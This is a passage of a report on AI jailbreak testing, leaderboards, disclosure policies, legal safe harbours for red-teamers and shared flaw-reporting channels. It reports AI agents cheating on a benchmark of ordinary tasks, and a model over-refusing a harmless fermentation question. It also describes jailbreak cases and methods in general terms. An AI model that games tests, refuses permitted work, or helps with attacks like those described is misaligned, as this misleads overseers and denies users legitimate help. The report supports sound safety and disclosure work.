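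The test is also fairly easy to pass. Attacks that adapt to the model's replies are expensive to run on this scale, and FAR.AI left them out. GPT-5.6 Sol withstood all 1,500 attacks, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention a universal jailbreak that got it to help with cyberattacks. Gleave estimates that a determined expert would need weeks to break OpenAI's or Anthropic's models. FAR.AI has never needed more than a few hours to break the best models that anyone can download. The first version of the leaderboard omits these models, which an attacker would probably find easiest to use, while FAR.AI works out a fair standard.

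Gemini and Grok resisted biological requests much better than chemical, nuclear or explosives requests, so Google and SpaceXAI evidently know how to protect a model but hadn't done it equally well in every field. Gleave attributes this gap to developers having started with biology, where it is also easier to separate dangerous requests from harmless ones. Google has argued that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work, but Anthropic and OpenAI have already done much of it. FAR.AI partly agrees with Google, attributing the strongest safeguards to more than a year of development.

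### What the companies did with the results

Before publishing, FAR.AI sent developers its unredacted report so they could correct errors and improve their safeguards. It tested Grok 4.5 in the week of 13 July and announced the results on 29 July, so SpaceXAI had about two weeks at most to respond. That is short by software standards, but the public version leaves out the details an attacker would need.

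It is hard to tell whether the ranking led to any fixes. Grok has since improved on a separate ranking by F5 Labs, part of the security company F5. In August, F5 Labs' *Capability Is Closing the Open-Closed Gap. Security Is Not* listed Grok 4.5 with the lowest security score, 45.20, down from 70.28 for Grok 4.3. F5 Labs' later *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* ranks Grok 4.7 third, with 93.31. SpaceXAI may have responded to the bad publicity, or it may have finished work it had already started. F5's test is different from FAR.AI's, so the higher score doesn't show that the attacks FAR.AI reported have stopped working.

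### Two rankings with a wider scope

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker has 17 benchmarks, two of which measure how often an attack gets a model to help with chemical or biological weapons on a single attempt. On the chemical test, OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra failed 1.4 per cent of the time and Google's Gemini 4 Neon 5.7 per cent.

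Those rates are low, but an attacker can try many times. If each attempt were independent, an attacker making 20 attempts would have a 25 per cent chance of breaking GPT-6.2 Astra and a 69 per cent chance of breaking Gemini 4 Neon. Real attempts aren't independent, so these figures are only a rough guide. Gray Swan found that the safeguards weaken under sustained pressure, according to iAfrica.

A developer's position depends heavily on the benchmark. Google's Gemini 4 Argon resisted prompt injection best and gave way within 15 attacks only 2.3 per cent of the time. But another Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, cheated in 62.8 per cent of runs on a test of whether agents complete ordinary tasks honestly. Grok 4.7, which did very well in F5's ranking, cheated in 50.9 per cent of runs on the same test.

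The Future of Life Institute grades companies instead of models. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public documents, benchmark results and a survey of the companies. The indicators include risk assessment, governance and whistleblower protection. The table compares the overall scores, on a scale where an A is 4.0, with those in the *AI Safety Index* (2025).

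| Company | July 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 (C+) | 2.66 (C+) |
| OpenAI | 2.10 (C) | 2.28 (C) |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 (C-) | 2.01 (C) |
| Meta | 1.06 (D) | 1.32 (D+) |
| xAI | 1.23 (D) | 0.65 (F) |

The institute changed its indicators between the two editions, so the small rises may not mean much. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) also reports that all four companies whose scores rose have weakened or dropped pledges to pause development if their models become too dangerous. The institute had been grading companies since 2024, but this evidently wasn't enough to make them keep those pledges.

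A good grade doesn't show that a company's model is hard to jailbreak. The Future of Life Institute gave Google DeepMind a C+ for risk assessment, the same as Anthropic and OpenAI, in the same month that FAR.AI put the cost of jailbreaking Gemini at $278. The institute also praised Meta because its bug bounties cover "catastrophic risk factors", but Barton-Cooper and Gleave list Meta among the companies whose bounties exclude jailbreaks.

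### Who pays the testers

FAR.AI depends mainly on donations. Its consulting policy, published in *We are committed to transparency*, limits funding from commercial AI developers to 10 per cent of its annual revenue. FAR.AI may sign an NDA to test an unreleased model, but it promises never to accept terms that would limit what it can say about publicly available models. It may delay publishing a flaw until the developer has fixed it, but the policy rules out delays meant to protect a company from competition. FAR.AI can therefore publish a bad result about a customer's released model, but the public may never learn what it found before the release.

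The two companies that did well on the leaderboard, OpenAI and Anthropic, have both worked with FAR.AI. Its newsletter *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* (2025) describes how FAR.AI found critical flaws in the safeguards of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 and helped the companies reduce the risks. According to The Cognitive Revolution, FAR.AI also included a few of its own techniques in the leaderboard's attacks, so the two companies may have had some practice defending against them. That would give them an advantage in the ranking, but it would also mean that the earlier testing had improved their safeguards.

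Favouritism probably doesn't explain the results. F5 also put Fable 5 first and Grok 4.5 last in August, and the Italian researchers' poems had worked far better on Google's models than on Anthropic's or OpenAI's.

Gray Swan has closer commercial ties to the companies it ranks. Its customers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, according to Forbes BiH's *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini*. Its co-founder Zico Kolter, who helped develop the automated attack strings of 2023, sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Gray Swan raised $40m partly to strengthen its relationships with leading developers, according to RegTech Analyst's *Gray Swan raises $40m to make AI deployment secure*. Its sales page *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship* offers developers findings "rigorous enough to cite in your model card", the document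 that describes a model's risks and tests.

Gray Swan says it funds its public evaluations itself and controls what it publishes. There is some evidence that its partners don't get special treatment. Gray Swan developed 12 benchmarks with Nvidia, but Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was the most vulnerable model on the prompt injection test, failing 94.3 per cent of the time.

However, Gray Swan also sells safety training for downloadable models. On 2 December it added prompt injection results for a version of the same Nemotron model labelled "Gray Swan Cygnet". If Gray Swan made this version safer, the original's very poor score also helps it sell that training. Outsiders can't easily check the scores, because Gray Swan keeps its test questions private to keep them out of training data. It could let a second evaluator rerun a sample of the questions in confidence.

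The Future of Life Institute's reviewers are mostly academics, and any bias they have is probably against the companies. One of them, David Krueger, calls the companies' lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous". The institute publishes only the average of the reviewers' grades, so readers can't see how much they disagreed.

### How much warning to give

Transluce, another non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published rules on when it will warn developers. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2026) divides findings into security vulnerabilities and behavioural flaws.

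Transluce counts a flaw as a security vulnerability only if it is reproducible, is widely agreed to be undesirable, gives malicious people meaningful help towards causing harm soon, and has a specific, feasible fix. These vulnerabilities include universal jailbreaks and the most serious weaknesses in safeguards against cyberattacks and biological weapons. Transluce generally tells the developer about them first and publishes within 60 days, though it may agree to wait longer if the developer is making a good-faith effort to fix the flaw. It may also warn other developers whose models could have the same flaw.

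Transluce mostly studies behavioural flaws, such as flattery, manipulation, hate speech and bad responses to people in a mental health crisis. It decides case by case whether to warn the developer before publishing. A chatbot may encourage a user's delusions because of how the developer trained it, and there may be no quick fix. An embargo would then mostly delay the warning to customers, and publishing the flaw would give criminals little help.

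Transluce's disclosure policy gives developers a reason to take jailbreak reports seriously. Transluce is less likely to give a company advance notice of a behavioural flaw if it thinks the company won't fix it. It may give no notice to a company that has no reasonable disclosure policy with safe harbour or has repeatedly retaliated against researchers. Like FAR.AI, though, Transluce may sign an NDA to get special access to a model, and the NDA would then override Transluce's policy.

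Transluce wrote the policy to comply with AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for independent evaluations. Under requirement 5.4, evaluators must publish and follow a policy for disclosing the vulnerabilities they find. Developers can then know how much notice to expect, and the public can check whether an evaluator treated a paying customer more leniently than that customer's competitors.

### Tuning to the test

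All 360 of FAR.AI's requests are harmful, so a model that refused every request would get a perfect score. Fable 5 is much more useful than that, but Gleave says it treated his question about how sake is fermented as a biology question and passed him to a weaker model. A ranking that also showed how many harmless requests each model blocks would give developers less reason to raise their scores by refusing too much.

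A developer could also use FAR.AI's unredacted report to block only the attacks that worked. FAR.AI could detect this by testing new combinations, since its techniques can be combined in hundreds of millions of ways. If the developer instead trained its safeguards to detect the techniques in any combination, it would still be optimising for the test. But its model would be safer, because unskilled attackers use the same public techniques. FAR.AI wants developers to do this and calls the result a minimal standard.

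Skilled attackers adapt to whatever defence they meet. NIST therefore argues that security tests have to keep changing, and recommends competitions in which people attack real models. Gray Swan runs such contests and uses the attacks in its tests. In November 2026, contestants made 5.7 million attempts on 26 models. Only 2.8 per cent worked, but 1,179 of the 4,508 contestants succeeded at least once. Developers would find it harder to tune a model to resist thousands of people than to resist a fixed list of attacks.

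Under its policy, Transluce may also withhold some of the prompts that worked when it reports a flaw, and use them later to check whether the developer has fixed the general problem or only blocked the reported examples.

The leaderboard can't have prompted Anthropic and OpenAI to build the safeguards that did best on it, because they introduced the first versions in May and July 2025, before it was published. It is more likely to influence companies that did badly, especially if customers use the results. FAR.AI suggests in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that governments could require its minimal standard when they buy AI systems. A company that failed would then lose sales as well as some of its reputation. But it would also have more reason to tune its model to the test, so FAR.AI would need to change the attacks regularly.

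## Legal protection and a shared place to report

An organisation such as FAR.AI can consult a lawyer before it tests a model, and it often works for the developer. A student who jailbreaks a chatbot from her own account has probably broken the terms of service, and reporting the jailbreak means admitting this to the developer in writing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that this stops some people from reporting, because many developers exclude jailbreaks from the programmes that offer legal protection.

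### What red-teamers risk

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) compared the rules of seven AI companies and found that OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and others prohibited jailbreaking in their terms of service. Developers need such a rule to ban criminals, but it also applied to people who meant to report what they found. The companies often said they welcomed independent research without explaining when they would allow it.

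The simplest penalty is to close the researcher's account. The team knew of cases where OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and the image-generation company Midjourney had suspended accounts during public interest research, but withheld most of the details to protect the people involved. They do describe the case of Reid Southen, an artist and one of the paper's authors. He helped show that Midjourney reproduced copyrighted images, and the company repeatedly suspended him without warning or explanation. It gave no refunds and blocked the credit cards and email addresses of people it had banned, which made starting again expensive and awkward.

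Southen was investigating copyright, not jailbreaks. Midjourney suspended researchers most often, while OpenAI frequently didn't enforce its rules. The team's other evidence comes from informal conversations among researchers who had gone ahead with their tests, so it leaves out anyone who was too worried to start. It shows that bans happened but not how common they were.

Even if bans are rare, they can change what people study, because a banned researcher also loses the account for all her other work. Longpre and colleagues report that many researchers tested Meta's Llama models, which they could run on their own computers without an account. Others may choose milder attacks that are less likely to annoy a company. Both choices are sensible for the researcher, but they leave fewer people looking for the most dangerous failures of the most popular chatbots.

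A lawsuit would be worse than a ban. Under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, a company can sue someone who uses its computers without authorisation or beyond what it has authorised. Lawyers disagree about how this applies to someone who types an unusual prompt into a public chatbot. When the New York Times sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case, alleging that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking. A cautious university lawyer would notice that argument, even though the Times was an opponent in court and not a red-teamer sending in a report.

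Prosecutors can also bring criminal charges under this law, but in 2022 the US Department of Justice announced that it would not do so for good-faith security research. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal officer, said the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research", according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. The policy defines good-faith research as work on a "security flaw or vulnerability", so developers who insist that a jailbreak is a content problem rather than a security flaw make it less clear that the policy protects the person who found it.

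President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 may add to the worry. It directs the Attorney General to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into or damage computers, according to *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (Rubin, Gass and colleagues, 2026). This does not threaten a red-teamer who has a jailbroken model attack his own test server, since he can authorise the attack himself. His legal position would be weaker if the model ended up on somebody else's server.

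### The copyright exemption

Researchers also worried about section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998. It generally prohibits getting around technical measures that control access to copyrighted work, such as the encryption on a film. A developer might argue that its safeguards are such a measure.

Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who runs the Copyright Office. In the round that ended in October 2024, AI researchers asked for an exemption to test whether AI systems are trustworthy. The Department of Justice and some members of Congress wrote in favour of legal protection. The NTIA, which the Copyright Office must consult, also supported the research.

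The Librarian refused the exemption. Applicants have to show that section 1201 itself is likely to hinder their lawful use of copyrighted works over the next three years (Federal Register, 2024). The Register of Copyrights, Shira Perlmutter, found that the researchers' problems came instead from "third-party control of online platforms", according to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*. An exemption from copyright law won't reopen a researcher's account if a company closes it. Perlmutter suggested that Congress or another agency might be better placed to help. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) quotes a Copyright Office official who stressed that the refusal was not a judgement on the research.

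The reasoning helps red-teamers more than the result suggests. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*, the Copyright Office concluded that three common techniques don't by themselves violate section 1201: using jailbreak prompts, opening a new account after a ban, and getting around limits on how quickly a user can send requests. A researcher threatened with a lawsuit under section 1201 could cite this in her defence. But she would have no exemption to rely on, and she might violate the section if she had to defeat encryption for research that isn't about security.

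The U.S. Copyright Office accepted petitions for the next round of section 1201 exemptions until 24 August 2026, and any it grants would run from October 2027. The Office has already said that jailbreak prompts fall outside section 1201, so red-teamers have more to gain from clearer rules on hacking and from promises by the companies than from an exemption.

### The campaign for a safe harbour

In the 2024 paper, Longpre and colleagues proposed two such promises. Under a legal safe harbour, a developer would agree not to sue people who research its models in good faith. It would treat their work as authorised under the hacking law, give up any copyright claim for bypassing its safeguards, and waive the parts of its terms that forbid the testing. If somebody else sued, the developer would make it known that the research was done in good faith. Researchers would have to report flaws promptly,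 leave other people's data alone, and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

When the paper came out, Anthropic and Meta both reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide what counted as good faith. A researcher who had embarrassed either company would therefore have needed that company to agree to protect her. Longpre and colleagues wanted to end this discretion so that she could defend her conduct in court.

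The other promise, a technical safe harbour, would protect researchers' accounts. Developers could let universities or non-profits approve researchers in advance, and give each organisation its own access keys so that they could trace any misuse back to it. Meta already does something similar by giving researchers access to social media data through the University of Michigan. A developer unwilling to give up that much control could instead run an open appeals process and restore the accounts of people it had banned by mistake.

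OpenAI and Anthropic give access to outsiders they select. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI vets the members of its red-team network and decides which of them to use for each job, and some may work only five to ten hours a year. Longpre and colleagues worry that such programmes favour people who have friends at the company or hold views it likes.

The researchers published their proposal with an open letter, which more than 300 people signed within days, according to ETCentric's *Researchers Call for Safe Harbor for the Evaluation of AI Tools*. In June, three of them made their case to the government in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024), pointing out that Congress encourages companies to protect security research but not AI safety research.

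By 2025 the campaign had grown to cover the whole process of reporting a flaw. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) called for standard reports, disclosure programmes that accept a wide range of flaws and offer a safe harbour, and a better way to pass reports to everyone affected. Its 34 authors include people who work at Google, Microsoft and CERT/CC, so the campaign was no longer limited to outside critics.

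In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel describe a standard report that would name the system, explain how to reproduce the flaw and identify the policy it violates. If the flaw is a bad answer, the report should also state how often the model gives it. This would help with the trouble Google's staff had when a reported prompt did nothing, because they would know roughly how many times to try it.

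A Disclosure Coordination Center would send each report to the companies that need it. For a jailbreak, these might include the model's developer, the site hosting its files and the makers of apps built on it. The centre would also set the embargo and handle requests to extend it. Myers's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* reports that the team was in talks with partners about a pilot.

### Which companies changed their terms

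Before the 2024 paper was published, OpenAI read a draft and extended its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". Longpre and colleagues welcomed this but thought it left some doubt about what was protected. A hobbyist with no university post, for example, might be unsure whether her work counts as academic.

HackerOne (2026) then offered all its customers a standard text, the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, launched on 20 January. A company that adopts it agrees not to take legal action over good-faith AI research, grants limited exemptions from its terms of service, and supports the researcher if a third party makes a claim. The guide to the text, HackerOne's *Safe Harbor*, lists "safety bypasses", which should cover jailbreaks, among the things people may test.

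The text meets the campaign's main demand, because a company can't decide alone that someone acted in bad faith. If the two sides disagree, they have to look to common practice among researchers. The company also can't withdraw its protection afterwards without clear evidence of bad faith.

HackerOne's AI safe harbour also has gaps. Companies have to opt in to it, whereas HackerOne switches on its older safe harbour for every new programme. The AI version covers only systems the company owns or controls, so a business that has built a chatbot on OpenAI's model can't promise anything on OpenAI's behalf. Adopting it doesn't change what a bounty accepts, so a company could promise not to sue a jailbreaker and still close his report as out of scope. It also doesn't commit companies to keeping researchers' accounts open.

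It's hard to tell how many developers have adopted HackerOne's standard text. When HackerOne announced it, the company named Anthropic as a customer but didn't name any company that had adopted the text. OpenAI runs its bounty on Bugcrowd, a competitor, and would have to write its own version. HackerOne has a commercial interest in the text because companies that want it have to be customers.

No company can promise researchers protection from criminal prosecution. Possessing images of child sexual abuse is illegal in many places, even for a researcher who made a model generate them only to prove that it could. Attaching those images to a report may also be a crime. Longpre and colleagues want governments to write clear rules for such tests, either in law or through a policy like the Justice Department's.

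### Designs for a common channel

A safe harbour protects a person who finds a jailbreak, but they still have to work out where to report it, and the jailbreak may affect a dozen companies. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) estimate in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that filling in a dozen organisations' forms could take a day or more.

In its work on how developers should set up their own programmes, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) distinguishes bounties for getting past safeguards from programmes for disclosing ways to do so. Parsons (2026), in *Vulnerability disclosure for AI safeguards*, quotes the NCSC's view that open programmes bring in more varied reports, while invite-only ones make the risks easier to manage. The NCSC suggests that a mixture may work best, in which anyone can report and trusted testers get extra access.

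This would suit OpenAI and Anthropic well. They could keep their private biology programmes for people who need the test questions and special accounts, and add an open form for everyone else, as Anthropic has partly done. Parsons, an executive at the bounty platform Intigriti, says a narrow public programme also helps a company find people to invite to its private ones. But the NCSC's design covers one company at a time, so a finder would still have to contact each developer separately.

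FLARE-AI, a free reporting tool, addresses that problem. Its developers, who include several leaders of the safe harbour campaign, released it on 1 July 2026. The finder fills in one form, and the tool turns her answers into a file that other organisations' software can read. She can send the file to AI developers, security agencies and public databases.

FLARE-AI's form first asks whether the flaw has already hurt anyone, whether someone could use it with bad intent, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, FLARE-AI directs the person reporting it to the authorities and won't accept the material. Otherwise, the form asks only the questions that fit the case. It requires six answers and allows up to 30.

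Of the twelve existing systems Longpre and colleagues studied, only three let people report anonymously. Staff who receive reports said they needed to know whether the finder had published the flaw or was about to, but only CERT/CC and Google asked. The team developed FLARE-AI with 49 experts, including people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and had security researchers try it on real flaws they had found earlier. The team has not yet measured whether the tool leads to more reports or faster fixes. At launch, only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports directly from it.

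CERT/CC is one of the organisations connected to FLARE-AI. Its staff and an AI security team at the same institute review each report and decide whether to contact the affected companies, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. They can issue CVE numbers and public notes, but a jailbreak will probably get only a note, as Time Bandit did.

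Trump's June executive order created a US government clearinghouse, led by the Treasury Secretary and voluntary for companies. Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* says it will coordinate the search for software vulnerabilities, check them, and help distribute patches. That covers the flaws an AI model finds in other people's software, but apparently not the jailbreak that made the model look for them. Carnegie Mellon University suggests that FLARE-AI and CERT/CC could become part of this process. Unless the government widened the clearinghouse's remit, people would have to report jailbreaks elsewhere.

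Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent organisation that does much more. It would take reports all year, rate them on a scale drawn up with the developers, and have outside specialists check dangerous answers. It would tell all affected companies and the relevant government bodies at the same time, then set a limited embargo. Developers would pay into a fund for rewards. The organisation would also publish how many jailbreaks it had received, how serious they were and how long each model's developer took to fix them.

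| Design | Who receives the report | Takes jailbreaks? | Who tells other developers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCSC's mixed programme | One developer | Yes | The finder |
| FLARE-AI with CERT/CC | Whoever the finder chooses | Yes | The finder, or CERT/CC if it takes the case |
| US clearinghouse | A body led by the Treasury | Apparently not | Not applicable |
| Barton-Cooper and Gleave's plan | An independent organisation | Yes | The organisation |

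### One report, three companies

Suppose a doctoral student finds a universal jailbreak that gets three companies' models to write ransomware. One of the companies also lets people download its model.

She opens FLARE-AI and answers that nobody has been hurt yet but that a criminal could use the jailbreak. She names the models and versions, notes that it worked in 40 of 100 tries on each, and leaves the ransomware itself out of the report. FLARE-AI suggests where to send the report. She chooses CERT/CC and the three developers, but she will have to send the file herself to any developer that isn't connected to FLARE-AI yet.

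CERT/CC's staff decide to take the case and contact all three companies. They can also ask a fourth, whose model the student couldn't afford to test, to try the jailbreak.

The first company trains a classifier on variations of her prompt and has a fix within ten days. The second replies that the ransomware wouldn't run and that the jailbreak isn't serious. The third doesn't answer. CERT/CC can pass messages on and keep a record, but it can't make the second company change its mind. Under Barton-Cooper and Gleave's plan, an outside specialist would test whether the ransomware runs, and all three companies would get the same rating. The organisation could also host the first company's training examples so that the other two could build their own classifiers sooner.

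CERT/CC publishes a note after 45 days, the same delay as in the Time Bandit case. The note describes the method in general terms and includes each company's reply, or records that there was none. The exact prompt stays secret because it still works on the third company's model and on copies that people have downloaded. The student gets public credit and can write her paper. Under the fuller plan, she would also get a reward.

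CERT/CC can already do most of what a shared place to report jailbreaks would do. Nobody yet provides a shared rating, common training data or a reward for jailbreaks that affect several companies.

### Changing the NDAs

If the student had first sent a similar finding about biological weapons to one of the private bounties, its NDA might have stopped her from using FLARE-AI. The bounties attract some of the most skilled testers, so a shared channel could miss many of the most useful jailbreaks unless the companies change their contracts.

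Besides the exceptions they want for governments and other affected developers, Barton-Cooper and Gleave would let participants describe their work in general terms once the developer has fixed the flaw or a reasonable period has passed. Without the time limit, a company could prevent publication permanently by never fixing the flaw.

They would also change the grading. Each developer would publish its criteria in enough detail for a biologist or security expert to apply them, and a participant whose report failed could ask an independent expert to review it. If the company overruled the expert, a senior manager would have to sign off on the decision. The expert would have to sign an NDA to see the dangerous answers, but published totals would still show the public how often the company overruled the experts.

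A developer could make all these changes without waiting for a new organisation or its competitors. Anthropic already requires no NDA for cyber jailbreaks.

### Leaks, floods and false researchers

Anyone who broke into a shared channel could get descriptions of many unfixed jailbreaks. FLARE-AI's developers acknowledge this danger and designed the tool not to store reports centrally. But the recipients keep copies, and any of those could leak. As a hypothetical example, if each recipient had a 2 per cent chance of leaking a report before a fix was ready, sending it to twelve recipients instead of one would raise the risk from 2 per cent to about 22 per cent. A centre could lower the risk by sending the working prompt only to companies whose models have the flaw and a general description to the rest. Jailbreaks also become public without a shared channel, since many people who find one post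 it on social media.

A flood of AI-written reports, like the one that overwhelmed Google's open-source bounty, may be a bigger problem. *Securing Open Source in the Age of AI* (Aniszczyk, Wheeler and Robinson, 2026) describes a growing burden on open-source projects generally. A tool that sends each report to a dozen companies would let one careless person waste a dozen teams' time.

A centre that checks reports before passing them on would save work instead. Suppose 950 of the 1,000 reports it gets each month are worthless, and each of those takes half an hour to reject. If twelve companies each read every report, they would spend a total of 5,700 hours a month on the worthless ones, while the centre would spend 475. But the centre would need money for staff, and a reward fund would attract even more reports. FLARE-AI allows both routes, so developers worried about getting too many reports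 could ask to receive only those CERT/CC has checked.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave would also verify the identity of everyone who submits a report. This would discourage spam and help keep dangerous material away from people who shouldn't have it, but it would also exclude people who want to stay anonymous because they fear a ban or a lawsuit. FLARE-AI doesn't require a name. The NCSC's mixed approach suggests a reasonable compromise, in which anyone can send a report and only those who want payment or special access have to identify themselves.

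A criminal might also claim to be a researcher. This is a weak objection to a legal safe harbour, because a court can look at what the person did and protect someone who reported a jailbreak and harmed nobody, but not someone who used it to defraud people. The objection is stronger against protecting researchers' accounts from suspension, because a developer that sees a user collecting instructions for a pathogen can't wait months to learn whether he will send in a report. The developer should be free to suspend him at once, provided that a person promptly reviews his appeal and restores the account if his explanation is credible.

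### Companies that stay out

All these designs are voluntary for AI developers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave concede that FLARE-AI depends on developers choosing to engage with it. The team that built FLARE-AI adds that large companies can connect their systems to it more easily than small ones can.

Fear of lawsuits may explain why some reports go unanswered. It could also keep companies away from a shared reporting centre, because the centre would hold a dated record outside their control. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite SB 3444, a bill that would limit developers' liability for mass harm caused by advanced AI, as evidence that developers care about lawsuits. OpenAI testified in favour of the bill in April 2026 and backed away after public criticism, while Anthropic opposed it from the start.

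The same record could help a developer if it showed that the company had fixed the flaw within a week. Staying out offers little protection, because CERT/CC can publish a note without the company's cooperation. Threatening the finder may make matters worse. Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn of what can happen when companies go too far with legal threats or break their promises, citing a security researcher who recently published six flaws in Microsoft's products.

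Governments could require companies to take part. The EU's AI Act already requires companies to report serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems, but FLARE-AI doesn't prepare reports for the AI Office, and a jailbreak that nobody has yet misused may not count as an incident. Barton-Cooper and Gleave hope that a centre's records could one day support compulsory deadlines for fixes. Regulators would need those records before they could set reasonable deadlines, because developers publish too little about how long fixes take.

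## Why some reports are fixed and others are not

Explaining why developers act on some reports and not others requires comparing individual cases. In the table, "discrete fix" means a change that stops the reported attack without redesigning the model, and "third parties" means people who may never have used the model.

| Report | Who could get hurt | Discrete fix? | Deadline or outside pressure | Outcome |
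|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Microsoft's customers | Yes, in several parts | Finders meant to publish | Microsoft fixed it in about five months |
| Data leak in Claude Code | Anthropic's customers | Yes | None reported | Anthropic fixed it in 11 days |
| Data leak through Claude's file service | Anthropic's customers | Yes | Finder published after Anthropic closed his report | Anthropic reopened the report, but the leak still worked 11 weeks later |
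| Hidden characters in Gemini | Google's users | Probably, since three competitors seemed to remove them | Finder published | Google declined to act |
| Theft of a model's last layer | OpenAI and Google | Yes | About 90 days' notice | Both restricted the settings |
| ChatGPT's training data | People whose text it printed | Only for the reported prompt | 90 days' notice | OpenAI blocked the prompt |
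| Automated attack strings | Third parties | Only for the published strings | Publication within days | Companies blocked those strings |
| Time Bandit | Third parties | Partly | CERT/CC published after 45 days | OpenAI mitigated it, perhaps incompletely |
| Chemical weapons jailbreak | Third parties | Unknown | None | xAI sent an automated reply |
| Poems | Third parties | Unclear | Press coverage of nine companies | One company replied; no known fix |
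| Network attacks with Claude | Third parties | Yes, at some cost to honest testers | None reported at first | Still open weeks later |
| Amazon's jailbreak of Fable 5 | Third parties | Yes, for that technique | Government order | Anthropic built a classifier within 18 days |
| Kimi models | Third parties | Not for downloaded copies | Press coverage of one company | Moonshot opened a review |
| Anthropic's private biology bounty | Third parties | Often | None, and an NDA | Anthropic says adjustments often take one to ten days |

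Companies acted most reliably when a flaw threatened their own property or their customers' data. But those flaws were also easier to fix, and 14 cases aren't enough to separate the two causes, especially since most of the cases are public only because the person who found the flaw chose to talk about it.

Comparisons within a single company are more useful than comparisons between companies. OpenAI dealt with the Time Bandit jailbreak only when CERT/CC reported it. Anthropic had lost a product because of Amazon's technique, and it acted much faster on that technique than on LayerX's loophole.

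Companies' bounty rules also suggest that it matters who bears the loss, since companies accept reports of model extraction far more readily than reports of jailbreaks. Ease of repair doesn't explain this well, because model extraction is also hard to prevent completely, as the attack on the last layer showed. Piao and colleagues also found 13 bounty programs that set separate prices for AI flaws, and nine of them pay more for these flaws than for most conventional flaws of similar severity. The companies behind those nine often class their AI products as "core assets".

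### When a fix pays

Assume that a developer fixes a flaw when the loss it would bear itself is greater than the cost of the fix. In symbols, it fixes the flaw if

*sH* + *P* > *C*

Here *H* is the expected harm to everyone if the flaw stays open, and *s* is the share of that harm the developer bears, for example through legal claims. *P* is any further loss the developer would suffer for leaving the flaw open, such as bad publicity or a government order. *C* is the cost of the fix, including staff time and business lost by refusing more harmless requests. Some companies openly weigh this cost. Piao and colleagues quote GitHub's rules, in which the company accepts a low risk as a "security/usability trade-off".

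All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the expected harm from a flaw is 10, say in millions of dollars, and the developer bears 1 of it. A fix costs 3, so the developer leaves the flaw open, even though the fix would prevent 7 more in harm than it costs. Then the finder says she will publish in 90 days, and the developer expects to lose 3 in reputation if the flaw is still open by then. Its expected loss is now 4, which is more than the fix costs, so it pays for the fix.

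Publicity has less effect when many companies share it. If nine companies split the same reputational loss equally, each loses a third of a point, which isn't enough to make any of them spend 3 points. This fits the companies' different responses to the poems and to Mindgard's report on Moonshot.

A deadline can also encourage the wrong fix. A developer may block only the reported prompt instead of training a classifier to recognise the whole method, if either would satisfy the press.

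| | Block the prompt | Block the method |
|---|---|---|
| Harm prevented | 2 | 10 |
| Developer's share of that harm | 0.2 | 1 |
| Bad publicity avoided | 3 | 3 |
| Cost | 1 | 3 |
| Developer's net gain | 2.2 | 1 |
| Harm prevented, minus cost | 1 | 7 |

The developer does better by blocking only the prompt than by blocking the method. OpenAI seems to have done roughly this about ChatGPT's training data. A finder can change this by withholding some working prompts and testing them before she publishes, as Transluce's policy allows. If the developer avoids bad publicity only when those prompts fail too, blocking one prompt leaves it 0.8 worse off, and blocking the method becomes the better choice.

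### NDAs, courts and governments

An NDA removes the threat of publication, so *P* falls to zero. It also reduces the expected harm, because fewer attackers learn of the jailbreak. If the harm falls from 10 to 4, the developer bears only 0.4. A fix costing 3 would still be worthwhile for society, but the developer has less reason to pay for it than it would without the NDA.

The model therefore predicts that developers will neglect jailbreaks reported through private bounties. Anthropic shows little sign of this, having used bounty reports to train better classifiers. A company that pays people to find jailbreaks has presumably already decided to fix at least some of them. The prediction may be more accurate for jailbreaks that are unusually hard to fix, but the NDA would also stop outsiders from hearing about them.

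Bounties may also reduce harm by making it less tempting to sell a jailbreak on the black market, whether or not the bounty comes with an NDA. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Anthropic has written that a malicious researcher might make such a sale if there were no legitimate, well-paid channels.

Liability law changes *s*. If courts made the developer pay for half the harm, it would expect to lose 5 and would fix the flaw without any publicity. A law that protected it from claims would have the opposite effect.

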